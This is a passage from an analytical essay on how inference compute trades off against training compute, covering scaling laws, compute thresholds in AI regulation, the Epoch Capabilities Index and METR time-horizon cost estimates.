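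The token counts also suggest that the two groups differ in more than size. Each count is the total for one run of the 198-question benchmark, so they come to at most about 560 and 8,100 tokens per question. The lower figure is typical of an ordinary written answer and the higher one of a long chain of reasoning. The comparison may well be between large models without reasoning training and smaller models with it. If so, the ratio mixes the effect of that training with the effect of extra tokens.

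### Two models from one developer

A comparison within one model family avoids some of this. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and both are reasoning models with low, medium and high effort settings. Epoch AI estimates that the larger one took 9 times the training compute, and OpenAI's model card gives a similar ratio in GPU-hours. According to Ruiloba Portilla, the larger model scored higher on every benchmark, but the gain from extra tokens varied widely. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose 5.15 times as steeply as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more from extra tokens.

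These slopes are gains per tenfold increase in tokens, not per additional token as Ruiloba Portilla describes them, because the calculation uses the logarithm of the token count. The calculation uses only the low and high effort settings, although the chart's caption mentions three, so each line runs through two points and could not reveal a plateau. The middle points exist for at least AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, because OpenAI had already plotted both models at all three settings on those tests. If the smaller model's slope was close to zero, a small change in it would also change the ratio of 5.15 a great deal.

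The larger model's scores rose faster with added inference than the smaller model's, mostly on the harder benchmarks. This suggests that inference replaces training less effectively on hard tasks, although Ruiloba Portilla concludes the opposite. A developer who saves on training has the smaller model, whose SciCode score rose only a fifth as fast, so replacing training there takes more inference, if it works at all. A mathematical model in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) supports this reading. In it, drawing more samples beats adding training data when the task is easy and the grader is good, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

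### What a controlled comparison would need

Averaging the ten best scores in each token band selects models by the outcome being studied, which inflates the average more in bands with more models. As a hypothetical example, suppose that models in two bands are equally good on average and that their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. If one band has 20 models and the other has 100, the top ten will average about 8 points above the mean in the first band and about 17 points above it in the second. The curve would rise by 9 points between the bands even though the extra tokens had no effect. In a band with ten or fewer models, the method averages all of them.

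The number of tokens a model writes depends on how its developer trained it and how hard the questions are for it, so models are not randomly assigned to token bands either. Newer models tend to write more and also benefit from better training methods, so a trend across the bands mixes the effect of those methods with the effect of longer answers. This is the same omitted-variable bias, here on the token axis. A weak model that writes very long answers can also create a false plateau by lowering the average of the highest band. In most half-year periods, the run with the most tokens did not have the best score, which is equally consistent with a false plateau and with true diminishing returns.

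The rate also changes over time. Ruiloba Portilla found that the curves shifted upwards from one half-year to the next, and that the token count of the best-scoring run generally grew. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison, GPT-5.2 matched the score of o4-mini, released eight months earlier, with about a ninth of the tokens. An exchange rate estimated from models released at different times averages over these changes.

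A controlled experiment would use several models that share a recipe and differ only in training compute, with reinforcement learning scaled up by a stated rule. The tester would run every model on the same tasks at the same series of budgets, from enough for a short answer to well past the point where scores plateau, and include all the scores in the analysis. Budgets would be counted in FLOP as well as tokens. At any chosen score, the exchange rate is the horizontal distance between two models' capability curves divided by the difference in their training compute, both in orders of magnitude. Measuring it at several scores would show whether it is constant. Jones's experiment comes close to this design, but for a board game. The gpt-oss models share a developer and release date but come in only two sizes.

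The tester would also have to decide how the models spend their budgets. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared several strategies under identical conditions and found that the best one depended on the type of model, the difficulty of the problem and the budget. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a similar dependence by modeling reasoning as a random walk through learned skills. Using a single strategy for all models would put some of them at a disadvantage, so the fairest exchange rate would use the best strategy for each model at each budget, but finding those strategies would take far more testing.

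### Train-to-Test scaling laws

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would treat training compute as one quantity, although developers choose two: the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, with F = 6ND. A small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly can have the same F, but the small one is cheaper to run. The Train-to-Test laws of Roberts and colleagues take this into account by choosing N, D and the number of samples k together. The aim is to

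minimise L(N, D, k) subject to 6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf

where C_train is the training budget, C_inf is the inference budget in FLOP per token across all samples, and L is the average negative logarithm of the chance that at least one of k samples is right. The fitted form adds one term to the Chinchilla law, the standard equation for training loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and the other constants come from the data. Using both budgets in full means that D = C_train/(6N) and k = C_inf/(2N). Substituting these gives

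L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C_train)^β + G(2N/C_inf)^γ

The second term falls as the model grows, and the third rises because a larger model is trained on less data for the same training compute. Chinchilla's optimum, at about 20 training tokens per parameter, balances those two. The last term also rises with N, because a fixed inference budget allows fewer samples from a larger model. Adding it moves the minimum towards smaller models trained on more data, which is known as overtraining.

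The other version of the law predicts accuracy directly. Putting the average success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k would overstate the benefit of sampling. If p = 0.2 for half the questions and p = 0 for the other half, the average is 0.1 and the formula predicts 65% accuracy with ten samples, but the true rate is 45%. Roberts and colleagues avoid this by fitting a Beta distribution to p across questions, whose shape depends on the model's predicted loss. The optimal amount of overtraining is even higher under this version than under the first.

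Results from models trained to test the prediction confirmed its direction. One comparison used LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, with 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP of training compute and 2 × 10^9 FLOP per token for inference. The best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and reached 49.9%, while the best Chinchilla-style model had 455 million and reached 27.3%. By the formulas above, the small model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the large one on about 20, and the inference budget allowed 27 samples from the small model but only two from the large one. Overtrained models also scored higher on the other seven tasks, and they still did after fine-tuning on the three tasks where Roberts and colleagues tried it.

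The result depends on how the test scores an answer. Roberts and colleagues calculated pass@k from the probability each model gave to the correct answer, which favours taking many low-compute samples because no one has to identify the correct one. Their recommendations for runs of 10^25 FLOP also extrapolate more than five orders of magnitude beyond the largest model they trained. The advice changes without counting the compute for repeated samples. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a joint law for pre-training and reinforcement learning compute that leaves this compute out and keeps the best number of pre-training tokens close to Chinchilla's.

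Commercial developers have been making models smaller relative to the Chinchilla optimum, as Roberts and colleagues recommend. Ruiloba Portilla finds that this relative size has roughly halved every 15 months. An exchange rate between training and inference compute measured on one generation of models may therefore not apply to the next, since the same training compute now goes into smaller models that use less inference compute per token.

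### The argument over training-compute thresholds

Exchange rates between training and inference compute matter legally because several laws single out AI models by training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, as did a since-revoked US executive order. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the EU threshold, the US order and the UK's emerging code, and found that none imposes an obligation on inference.

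*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argued that this could make the whole approach unworkable. By Ord's rule of thumb, each order of magnitude of inference is equivalent to 0.7 orders of pre-training, an exchange rate of 1.43 orders of inference per order of pre-training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform roughly like one trained with 10^27. At the corrected GPQA rate of 1.16, the same increase in inference would replace more training compute, about 3.4 orders of magnitude.

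Both calculations assume that the trade-off holds over four orders of magnitude of inference compute. In Villalobos and Atkinson's table, only repeated sampling covers that range, and only when checking takes little compute. Its rate is 2.0 orders of magnitude of inference per order of training, so the gain would be equivalent to two orders of magnitude of training compute. Ord acknowledges that the gains plateau but expects developers to raise the limits, and points out that o3 used 10,000 times the compute of o1-mini on ARC-AGI. However, those are different models, and the two published runs of the o3 preview differed in compute by a factor of only 172.

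Ruiloba Portilla replies that training compute still limits what a model can do. Returns to inference diminished in every period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any number of tokens, so the best performance requires both. This argument is weaker than it looks, partly because the plateaus may come from how the analysis groups models, and partly because it leaves out repeated sampling, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. The results also depend on how inference is measured. When Roberts and colleagues gave their models equal inference FLOP instead of equal tokens, Chinchilla-style models did not improve steadily with training compute, because the larger ones could generate fewer samples within the same compute budget.

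The reply also addresses a different question from the one regulators use a threshold to answer. A regulator who sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP wants to catch models that can do certain dangerous things. If a model below the threshold can do them with enough inference, the threshold has missed it, even if a model above the threshold would do them better. Ruiloba Portilla's evidence is more relevant to a regulator who only wants to find the most capable models. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, accepts that those will probably still be the ones with the most training compute. In this later version of his argument, he says that inference scaling complicates thresholds, and no longer that it breaks them.

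Ord's other concern is that developers could use inference to train better models. A model that thinks for a long time produces good answers, a new model learns to give them quickly, and the cycle repeats. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way. Ruiloba Portilla considers this harder to dismiss, because small models and falling prices make such training data cheap, although public data cannot show whether developers have made the cycle work. According to Ord, inference used during training counts towards the EU threshold, but the Act's oversight begins only when a developer puts the model on the EU market.

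Regulators could account for inference by lowering the training compute threshold, but the uncertainty in the exchange rate makes it hard to know how far. To cover models run with 100 times the usual inference, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 2 × 10^23 at an exchange rate of 1.16. The GPQA bands allow rates from 0.8 to 2.3, which give thresholds from about 3 × 10^22 to 1.4 × 10^24. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), which defends thresholds as an easy first filter, also warns that the equivalence may differ between tasks.

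Counting inference compute towards the threshold would be harder still, because the total would depend on how each customer uses the model. Ord suggests a lower threshold for models trained to use large inference budgets, or capability tests that assume such budgets. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to account for inference compute, and the AI Act lets regulators designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. California's law has no such provision.

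## The Epoch Capabilities Index and its fit to training compute

Most of the exchange rates in the last section came from single benchmarks, which are useful for only a few years before the best models answer nearly every question correctly. To track capability for longer, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Analysts use it to estimate algorithmic progress and to judge whether AI is improving faster than before. The statistical model behind the index has no term for the inference budget, so both results depend on how large a budget testers give each model.

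### How the index turns scores into capability

The equation comes from Ho and colleagues, who adapted it from the methods that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. It predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-curve that runs from 0 to 1. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

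Ho and colleagues jointly estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The average model had scores on only about seven benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, because other models and benchmarks link them. The data determine only relative positions, so the choice of scale is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at high effort at 2.65. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so one of the original units equals about 24 index points.

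According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the public index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI has moved to a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model, but it uses the same equation and still relies only on benchmark scores.

### Where the missing budget goes

Ho and colleagues mention inference compute among the test settings that can change a score, but their equation leaves it out. The natural place for it is next to capability:

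score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m + g ln T_mb − D_b))

Here T_mb is model m's budget on benchmark b, and g is the gain in capability each time the budget grows by a factor of e (about 2.7).

If the data follow this equation and an analyst fits the simpler one, the other parameters absorb the missing term. When every model has the same budget on a given benchmark, the term lowers that benchmark's estimated difficulty, and comparisons between models stay fair. When one model has the same large budget on every benchmark, the term goes into its estimated capability, which becomes C_m + g ln T_m and so describes the model together with its budget. Real data fall between these cases, and g also differs between benchmarks. A benchmark on which thinking helps a lot will separate reasoning models from others unusually sharply, so the fit may also give it too steep a slope.

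On ARC-AGI, which has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, the o3 preview's scores of 75.7% and 87.5% correspond to capabilities of about 151 and 155. The difference of about four points comes entirely from drawing more samples. The effect on a model's overall index value would be smaller, because the index also includes its scores on other benchmarks.

### Algorithmic progress from the Llama slope

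Ho and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress with the straight line from the first section, here with natural logarithms: C = k ln F + b. They take the slope k from families of models that share a training recipe, so that better algorithms don't inflate it. The three families with enough data were Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k is 0.168, so a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

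Ho and colleagues then subtract k ln F from each model's capability to get its b, and measure how fast b rises among models at the frontier of capability. They exclude distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, because the compute of their final training run leaves out much of the compute that went into producing them. Among the rest, b rises by 0.297 a year. The training compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. They give a range of 1 to 50 for this factor, which is wide mostly because k is so uncertain.

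None of the Llama models in these families thinks at length before answering, so k measures the return to training compute when answers are short. By contrast, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 is a reasoning model. The method subtracts a slope measured on the first kind of model from the capabilities of the second, and whatever remains counts as algorithmic progress. If budgets grew, the measured rise in b is

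Δb + g Δ ln T

and the 0.297 includes both terms.

The Llama slope may also be wrong for reasoning models, in either direction. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI puts the two gpt-oss models 3.9 points apart. Since the larger one took 9 times the training compute, k would be about 0.07, less than half the Llama figure. A lower k would raise the estimate of algorithmic progress. But the uncertainty ranges of the two models overlap, and the same data are also consistent with a k well above 0.168.

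### What the fit makes of o1

In Ho and colleagues' results, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and o1 at high effort 2.28. With the average Llama slope, the gap of 0.51 is equivalent to exp(0.51/0.168), or about 21 times more training compute. The answer varies a lot with the family that supplies the slope:

| Source of k | k | Algorithmic progress per year | GPT-4o to o1, as a factor of training compute |
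|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 17 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 70 |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 6 times | 21 |

Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 slope least, but they found no clear reason to exclude it.

Observers commonly assume that OpenAI built o1 on the same base model as GPT-4o, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. If it did, and if reasoning training added at most 20% to the compute, training compute accounts for a factor of at most 1.2. The remaining factor of at least 17 would count as algorithmic progress, about 1.6 years' worth at the average rate. The calculation attributes none of that factor to o1's much larger inference budget.

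The factor of 21 is about twice Epoch AI's separate tenfold estimate for reasoning training. Much of the difference could come from the slope. The tenfold figure relies on a curve through successive GPT models, which is too steep. As a check, Ho and colleagues got a k of 0.22 by estimating it from all models at once, a method with the same bias. With that slope, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 shrinks to a factor of 10.

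The gain from reasoning differs for other pairs of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a limit of 64,000 thinking tokens is only 0.25 units above the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is equivalent to 4.4 times the training compute. No single multiplier of training compute describes what reasoning added, even on a scale meant to average over benchmarks.

### From separate effort settings to the best score

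The index once had a separate entry for each effort setting. In data from that period, covering 147 models, Epoch AI gives these values:

| Model | With less thinking | With more thinking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 136.2 (none) | 139.2 (64,000 tokens) | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 136.3 (none) | 140.2 (32,000 tokens) | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 138.1 (none) | 142.5 (32,000 tokens) | 4.4 |
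| o3-mini | 138.6 (medium) | 140.5 (high) | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 (medium) | 149.6 (high) | −0.4 |

An analyst who applied the Llama slope to the two entries for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would conclude that the thinking version was trained with three times as much compute as the other, or with much better algorithms, even though both versions have the same weights.

These differences suggest roughly how much the budget could affect the estimate of 6 times a year. Suppose that thinking added 4 index points, or 0.17 of Ho and colleagues' units, to every frontier model from late 2024 onwards but to none before. Partway through about two and a half years of data, this step would raise a fitted trend by about 0.09 a year. Without the step, b would rise by about 0.2 a year and algorithmic progress would be about 3.4 times a year. Whether to remove the step depends on whether a forecaster counts the one-time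 discovery of reasoning training as algorithmic progress.

The GPT-5 row shows a weakness of having separate entries for each effort setting. GPT-5 scored higher at high effort than at medium on both benchmarks that Epoch AI lists there, Mock AIME and FrontierMath, but its overall index value was lower at high effort, probably because the two settings were not tested on the same set of benchmarks. Effort labels can also be wrong. Aigazine, an online magazine, reported that a bug had made Epoch AI run GPT-5 at medium effort when it meant to test high effort, and that both settings had the same index value after the correction.

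Epoch AI now publishes one value per model. For each benchmark, it takes the model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort and inference provider. It combines only versions with the same name and release date. Epoch AI says it aims to capture the upper end of each model's capabilities. Mordi, also writing in Aigazine, reported that the old approach counted models with several configurations more than once.

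The new rule removes the arbitrary choice of one effort setting per model. It also pools results from different settings, so a model's value depends less on which setting testers ran on each benchmark. This is a sensible convention for someone who wants to know the best a model has done on each test.

The best-score rule does not hold the inference budget constant, even within one model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on Mock AIME with a limit of 64,000 thinking tokens, where it scored 58%, but best on FrontierMath with 16,000, where it scored 4% instead of 3%. o4-mini scored 19% on FrontierMath at medium effort and 17% at high effort. Each model's capability estimate therefore combines scores from different budgets, and the published value does not show which setting produced which score.

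Some of those small differences are probably noise, so taking a model's best result tends to overstate its true score. If a model's true score is the same at four settings and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the best of the four will be about 2 points too high on average. Older models usually had one setting, so this error favours newer ones. More testing can raise a model's index value even if neither the model nor its largest budget has changed.

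The rule also lets the inference budget grow over time. In data through December 2025, Epoch AI labels GPT-5.1 as "high" and GPT-5.2 as "xhigh", a setting above high. When a developer adds a higher setting that scores better, the extra thinking raises the new model's index value just as better training would.

The index's scale also depends on an effort setting. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI initially set the score of GPT-5 at medium effort to 150. It now sets GPT-5's score to 150 using the model's best result on each benchmark. If this change raised GPT-5's underlying capability estimate, each index point now represents a slightly larger improvement. That would change growth rates measured in points per year, but not the ratio between two growth rates.

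### How much of the acceleration could come from larger budgets

Three analyses of the index have found that progress sped up. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the frontier and found a break in April 2024, after which capability rose 1.95 times as fast. But their method also found accelerations in 38% of simulated datasets that had none, and the ratio of 1.95 fell just short of their threshold of 2. A later analysis by Epoch AI, with 149 models, put the break in the same month. Growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, but the 90% range for the ratio was 1.3 to 3.1, and the break could have come anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

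The third approach fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later data, and this split did best overall on the three measures that showed an acceleration. With data from September 2026, the frontier rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. Claude Fable 5 has the highest value in those data, 162.5.

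The April 2024 break date is weaker evidence against reasoning models as the cause than it seems, even though o1-preview came out that September. Both break analyses forced their two segments to meet, and a method that does this will turn a sudden jump in September 2024 into a gradual acceleration that starts months earlier. In the September 2026 data, the two lines are 4.7 points apart on the day of o1-preview's release, and if extended backwards they cross in early February 2024.

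The contrast between 14 and 6 points a year also depends heavily on GPT-4. The line for non-reasoning models starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, which was so far ahead that it led the index for about a year, as Epoch AI notes. Refitting the line without GPT-4 raises its slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year. That is probably too high, because the line then starts just as rivals caught up. But it shows that frontier models without long thinking were already improving quickly in 2024, and that the later speed-up may be closer to 1.3 times than to 2.2 times.

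Larger inference budgets could explain much of the jump between the two lines. The jump was 4.7 points, and turning on thinking added 3.0 to 4.4 points to the three Claude Sonnet models. Larger budgets explain the steeper slope less easily, because a one-time switch to thinking raises the line without making it steeper. The slope would increase only if budgets kept growing or models kept getting more out of them.

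Claude 3.7 Sonnet's longest chains of thought on MATH Level 5 had 10 to 15 times as many tokens as its answers without thinking, and thinking raised its index value by 3.0 points. As a rough estimate, then, a tenfold increase in budget added a little under 3 points. At that rate, budgets would have to grow several hundredfold every year to explain the full difference between 14 and 6 points a year. If the older trend was really 10.8 points a year, growth of about 15 times a year would be enough. The index data do not include token counts, so they cannot show how fast budgets actually grew.

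Five of the 13 reasoning models that set a new record are OpenAI's Pro versions, from o3-pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, which use more computation on each answer than the standard versions. In 2025, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro were less than half a point ahead of their standard counterparts. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was 3.0 points ahead of GPT-5.5. Refitting the line without the Pro versions lowers its slope only from 14.2 to 13.2 points a year, so the Pro versions did not create the trend. This is only a partial check, because the standard versions also gained higher effort settings over the same period, and the refitted line still includes any improvement from those settings.

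The index values of the Claude Sonnet models suggest that inference budgets and training worked together. Between February and September 2025, the versions without thinking improved by 1.9 points and the versions with thinking by 3.3, so the benefit of thinking grew. Over the same period, the thinking limit fell from 64,000 to 32,000 tokens. The newer model may not have written fewer tokens, but the lower limit makes it less likely that larger budgets alone explain the improvement. In the equation with T, the growing benefit of thinking is a rise in g, which a fixed g cannot capture. Outsiders can no longer measure this rise because the current index gives only one value per model.

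## METR's time horizon and the cost of reaching it

METR measures capability in human working time instead of index points, and its stated rule for the inference budget is to give each model enough tokens for its success rate to level off. If that works, a fit of time horizons to training compute needs no separate term for the budget. But giving each new model enough tokens may also cost more, and analysts disagree about how much of the growth in time horizons comes from higher spending.

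### From human working time to a horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as fast as they can. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the successful human times. A model then attempts every task six times inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. METR fits an S-curve to the results:

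P(success) = σ(β (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. The equation has the same form as the one used for the ECI, except that human time replaces an estimated difficulty.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. Those values imply a β of about 0.57, so the curve predicts success on about 29% of eight-hour tasks. Because METR fits one curve to all the tasks, a few more successes on eight-hour tasks would also raise the 50% horizon.

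In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task suite, which expanded it from 170 tasks to 228. On this version, GPT-4 has a time horizon of just under 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. The time horizon of the best models doubled every 131 days when measured from 2023, and every 89 days when measured from 2024.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty in the time people take to complete the tasks affects the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The data are especially weak for long tasks, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight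 hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

Multiplying the human time for a task by the same factor does not always raise its difficulty by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, and found almost no rise between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

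### When the plateau rule works

METR's original 2025 paper stated the budget rule, and METR's later review of capability metrics describes this kind of measurement as the score at a practical plateau. In November 2025 METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest limit METR had set up to then. The model used the tokens productively, but the gains beyond 5 million were modest. Part of the increase didn't allow any extra work, because the interface METR had to use made the scaffold use more tokens per action. The same token limit can therefore allow different amounts of work for different models.

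METR's announcement of version 1.1 gives no token limit. METR's current description of its method mentions a token and time limit without giving figures, and adds that staff check afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. Analysts can work out spending from the token counts in METR's published run data, but the headline table of horizons doesn't include it.

The rule assumes that success levels off at a budget METR can afford and that METR can tell when it has. METR notes in its review that the plateau score is undefined if a curve keeps rising. A flat stretch can also be misleading. METR reminds a model to submit its solution when its tokens are nearly gone, and some curves jump at that point. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord infers from a METR chart that those models were still making progress while their curves looked flat. METR had published the chart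 to show that it might have stopped GPT-5 too early.

Even a real plateau depends on the scaffold as well as the model. In preliminary tests with Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an estimated horizon of less than an hour.

A curve can also flatten because the suite is running out of tasks the model might still solve. METR calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched, on each task, whichever existing agent did best, and got only about 10 hours on the suite it used in November 2025. On version 1.1 of the suite, it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The statistical method matters more as fewer unsolved tasks remain. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and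 colleagues, November 2026) describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

### Ord's case that hourly costs are rising

The height of a plateau does not show how much it cost to reach. Ord asked METR for its cost data and learned that total spending would not show this either, because METR sometimes spends just enough to reach the plateau and sometimes many times more. The extra spending does no harm if the aim is only to find the plateau's height.

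Ord instead used METR's log-log chart of time horizon against the spending limit per task. He defined a model's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% horizon divided by the length of that horizon. The hours measure how long the task takes a human, so the cost of a two-hour task is divided by two even if the model finishes it in ten minutes. If x is the spending limit per task and H(x) is the horizon at that limit, the hourly cost is x/H(x), and points with equal hourly cost lie on a line of slope 1.

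Each curve has a sweet spot, where it just touches the cheapest such line and the hourly cost is lowest. Below this point, a 1% larger allowance raises the horizon by more than 1%, and above it by less. At the saturation point, the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so a 10% larger allowance adds only 1% to the horizon. Ord acknowledges that a tenth is somewhat arbitrary, as any definition of where a plateau starts would be.

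| Model | Point on the curve | Cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon, 1.5 hours | $350 |

The human engineers on the same chart cost $120 an hour at best. For GPT-5, the figures imply an allowance of about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, so a horizon 2.7 times as long requires an allowance about 25 times as large.

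Across models, longer horizons correlated with higher hourly costs at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend comes partly from unsustainable growth in inference compute. If so, models would be too expensive for ordinary use when they first reached a given horizon, and practical applications would fall further and further behind the trend.

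The evidence has gaps, several of which Ord lists. The chart covers few models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date. METR had no proper prices for o3 and GPT-5 at the time and estimated them from o1's, so the curves for those two models may belong further to the left. The same two models account for much of the apparent rise.

### Larger tasks and larger budgets

Cost per task can also rise because the tasks are larger. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, measures a task's size by what it would cost to have a human do it, and uses the term "inference scaling" only when spending rises relative to that cost.

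With a human wage of w per hour, the cost ratio of a task is ρ = x/(wt), and so

log x = log ρ + log w + log t

Suppose that a model's horizon grows from one hour to four and its cost per task from $4 to $16. At a human wage of $120 an hour, the model costs 3.3% as much as a person both times, and all of the extra spending is due to the longer task. If the cost per task had grown to $160 instead, the ratio would have risen to 33%. A developer can't repeat that tenfold increase many times before the model costs more than a person.

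Greenblatt explains the difference using a frontier, the longest horizon that can be reached at each level of spending. For humans the frontier is a straight line of slope 1 on logarithmic axes, because twice the pay buys twice the working time. He expects a model's frontier to follow a similar line at first, usually at lower cost than a human's, and then to bend as further spending adds less to the horizon. A better model reaches the same horizon at a slightly lower cost, and its frontier stays straight for longer.

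If the horizontal axis shows cost as a share of human cost, the straight part becomes nearly vertical. A new model that extends this part upward completes larger tasks at the same relative cost, and such progress could continue without making AI labour less competitive. A new model that gains mainly at the right of the chart, where spending approaches human cost, can make use of a larger budget.

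Greenblatt suspected that progress in 2025 was mostly of the first kind, with exceptions such as gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on far more inference relative to human cost. His charts clarified what to measure, but they used invented data and so could not settle the argument with Ord.

### What successful runs cost

A later reanalysis of METR's published runs tested this directly. It defined the cost ratio as the average inference cost of a successful run divided by the cost of having a human do the same task. For each model, it used only successful runs on tasks about 0.8 to 1.26 times as long as the model's 50% horizon. It calculated inference costs from each run's token count and the average of the model's input and output prices.

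For current frontier models, the median ratio was about 3%, and it showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Among successful tasks, longer ones had lower ratios than shorter ones, though probably because models succeed only on those long tasks that happen to need little work.

Ord's figures differ from the 3% figure partly because they are based on spending limits rather than actual spending. The x-axis of METR's chart shows the most a model may spend on any one task. The horizon at that limit depends on successes throughout the suite, including on tasks much longer than the horizon. Once the limit passed $10, most of the growth in GPT-5's horizon came from successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Ord's method divides a limit large enough for those tasks by a horizon of about two hours. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. Across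 models, the method overstated the median hourly cost of such runs by a factor of 9 to 64, and variation that large could create or hide a trend.

Another reason METR's curves exaggerate the cost of short tasks is that METR ran each model once with a large budget, then estimated performance at smaller budgets by counting every run still unfinished at that point as a failure. An agent told of the smaller budget could have planned for it and submitted earlier, so the curves lie below the true frontier at small budgets. This probably distorts the sweet spots most, since they depend on the part of the curve where early submission matters.

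### The cost of failures

The 3% figure is too low as an estimate of what a user would pay for finished work, because it leaves out failed runs. If a model succeeds with probability p, and successful and failed runs cost s and f on average, a user who retries until one works pays

s + f (1 − p)/p

per success. At p = 0.5 this is s + f. If failures cost as much as successes, the ratio doubles from 3% to 6%, and if they cost ten times as much it rises to 33%. The user must also be able to tell which runs failed.

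Retrying doesn't always help, because a 50% horizon is an average over different tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. For the tasks it never solves, the cost per success is infinite. A company would have to recognise such tasks in advance, or pay for a few failed attempts and then pay a person to do the work.

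When the reanalysis included failures, the median ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but hardly changed for most other models, and there was still no upward trend. However, a median can hide a few very expensive runs. If nine runs in ten cost $1 and the tenth costs $100, the median is $1, but the user pays an average of almost $11 per run.

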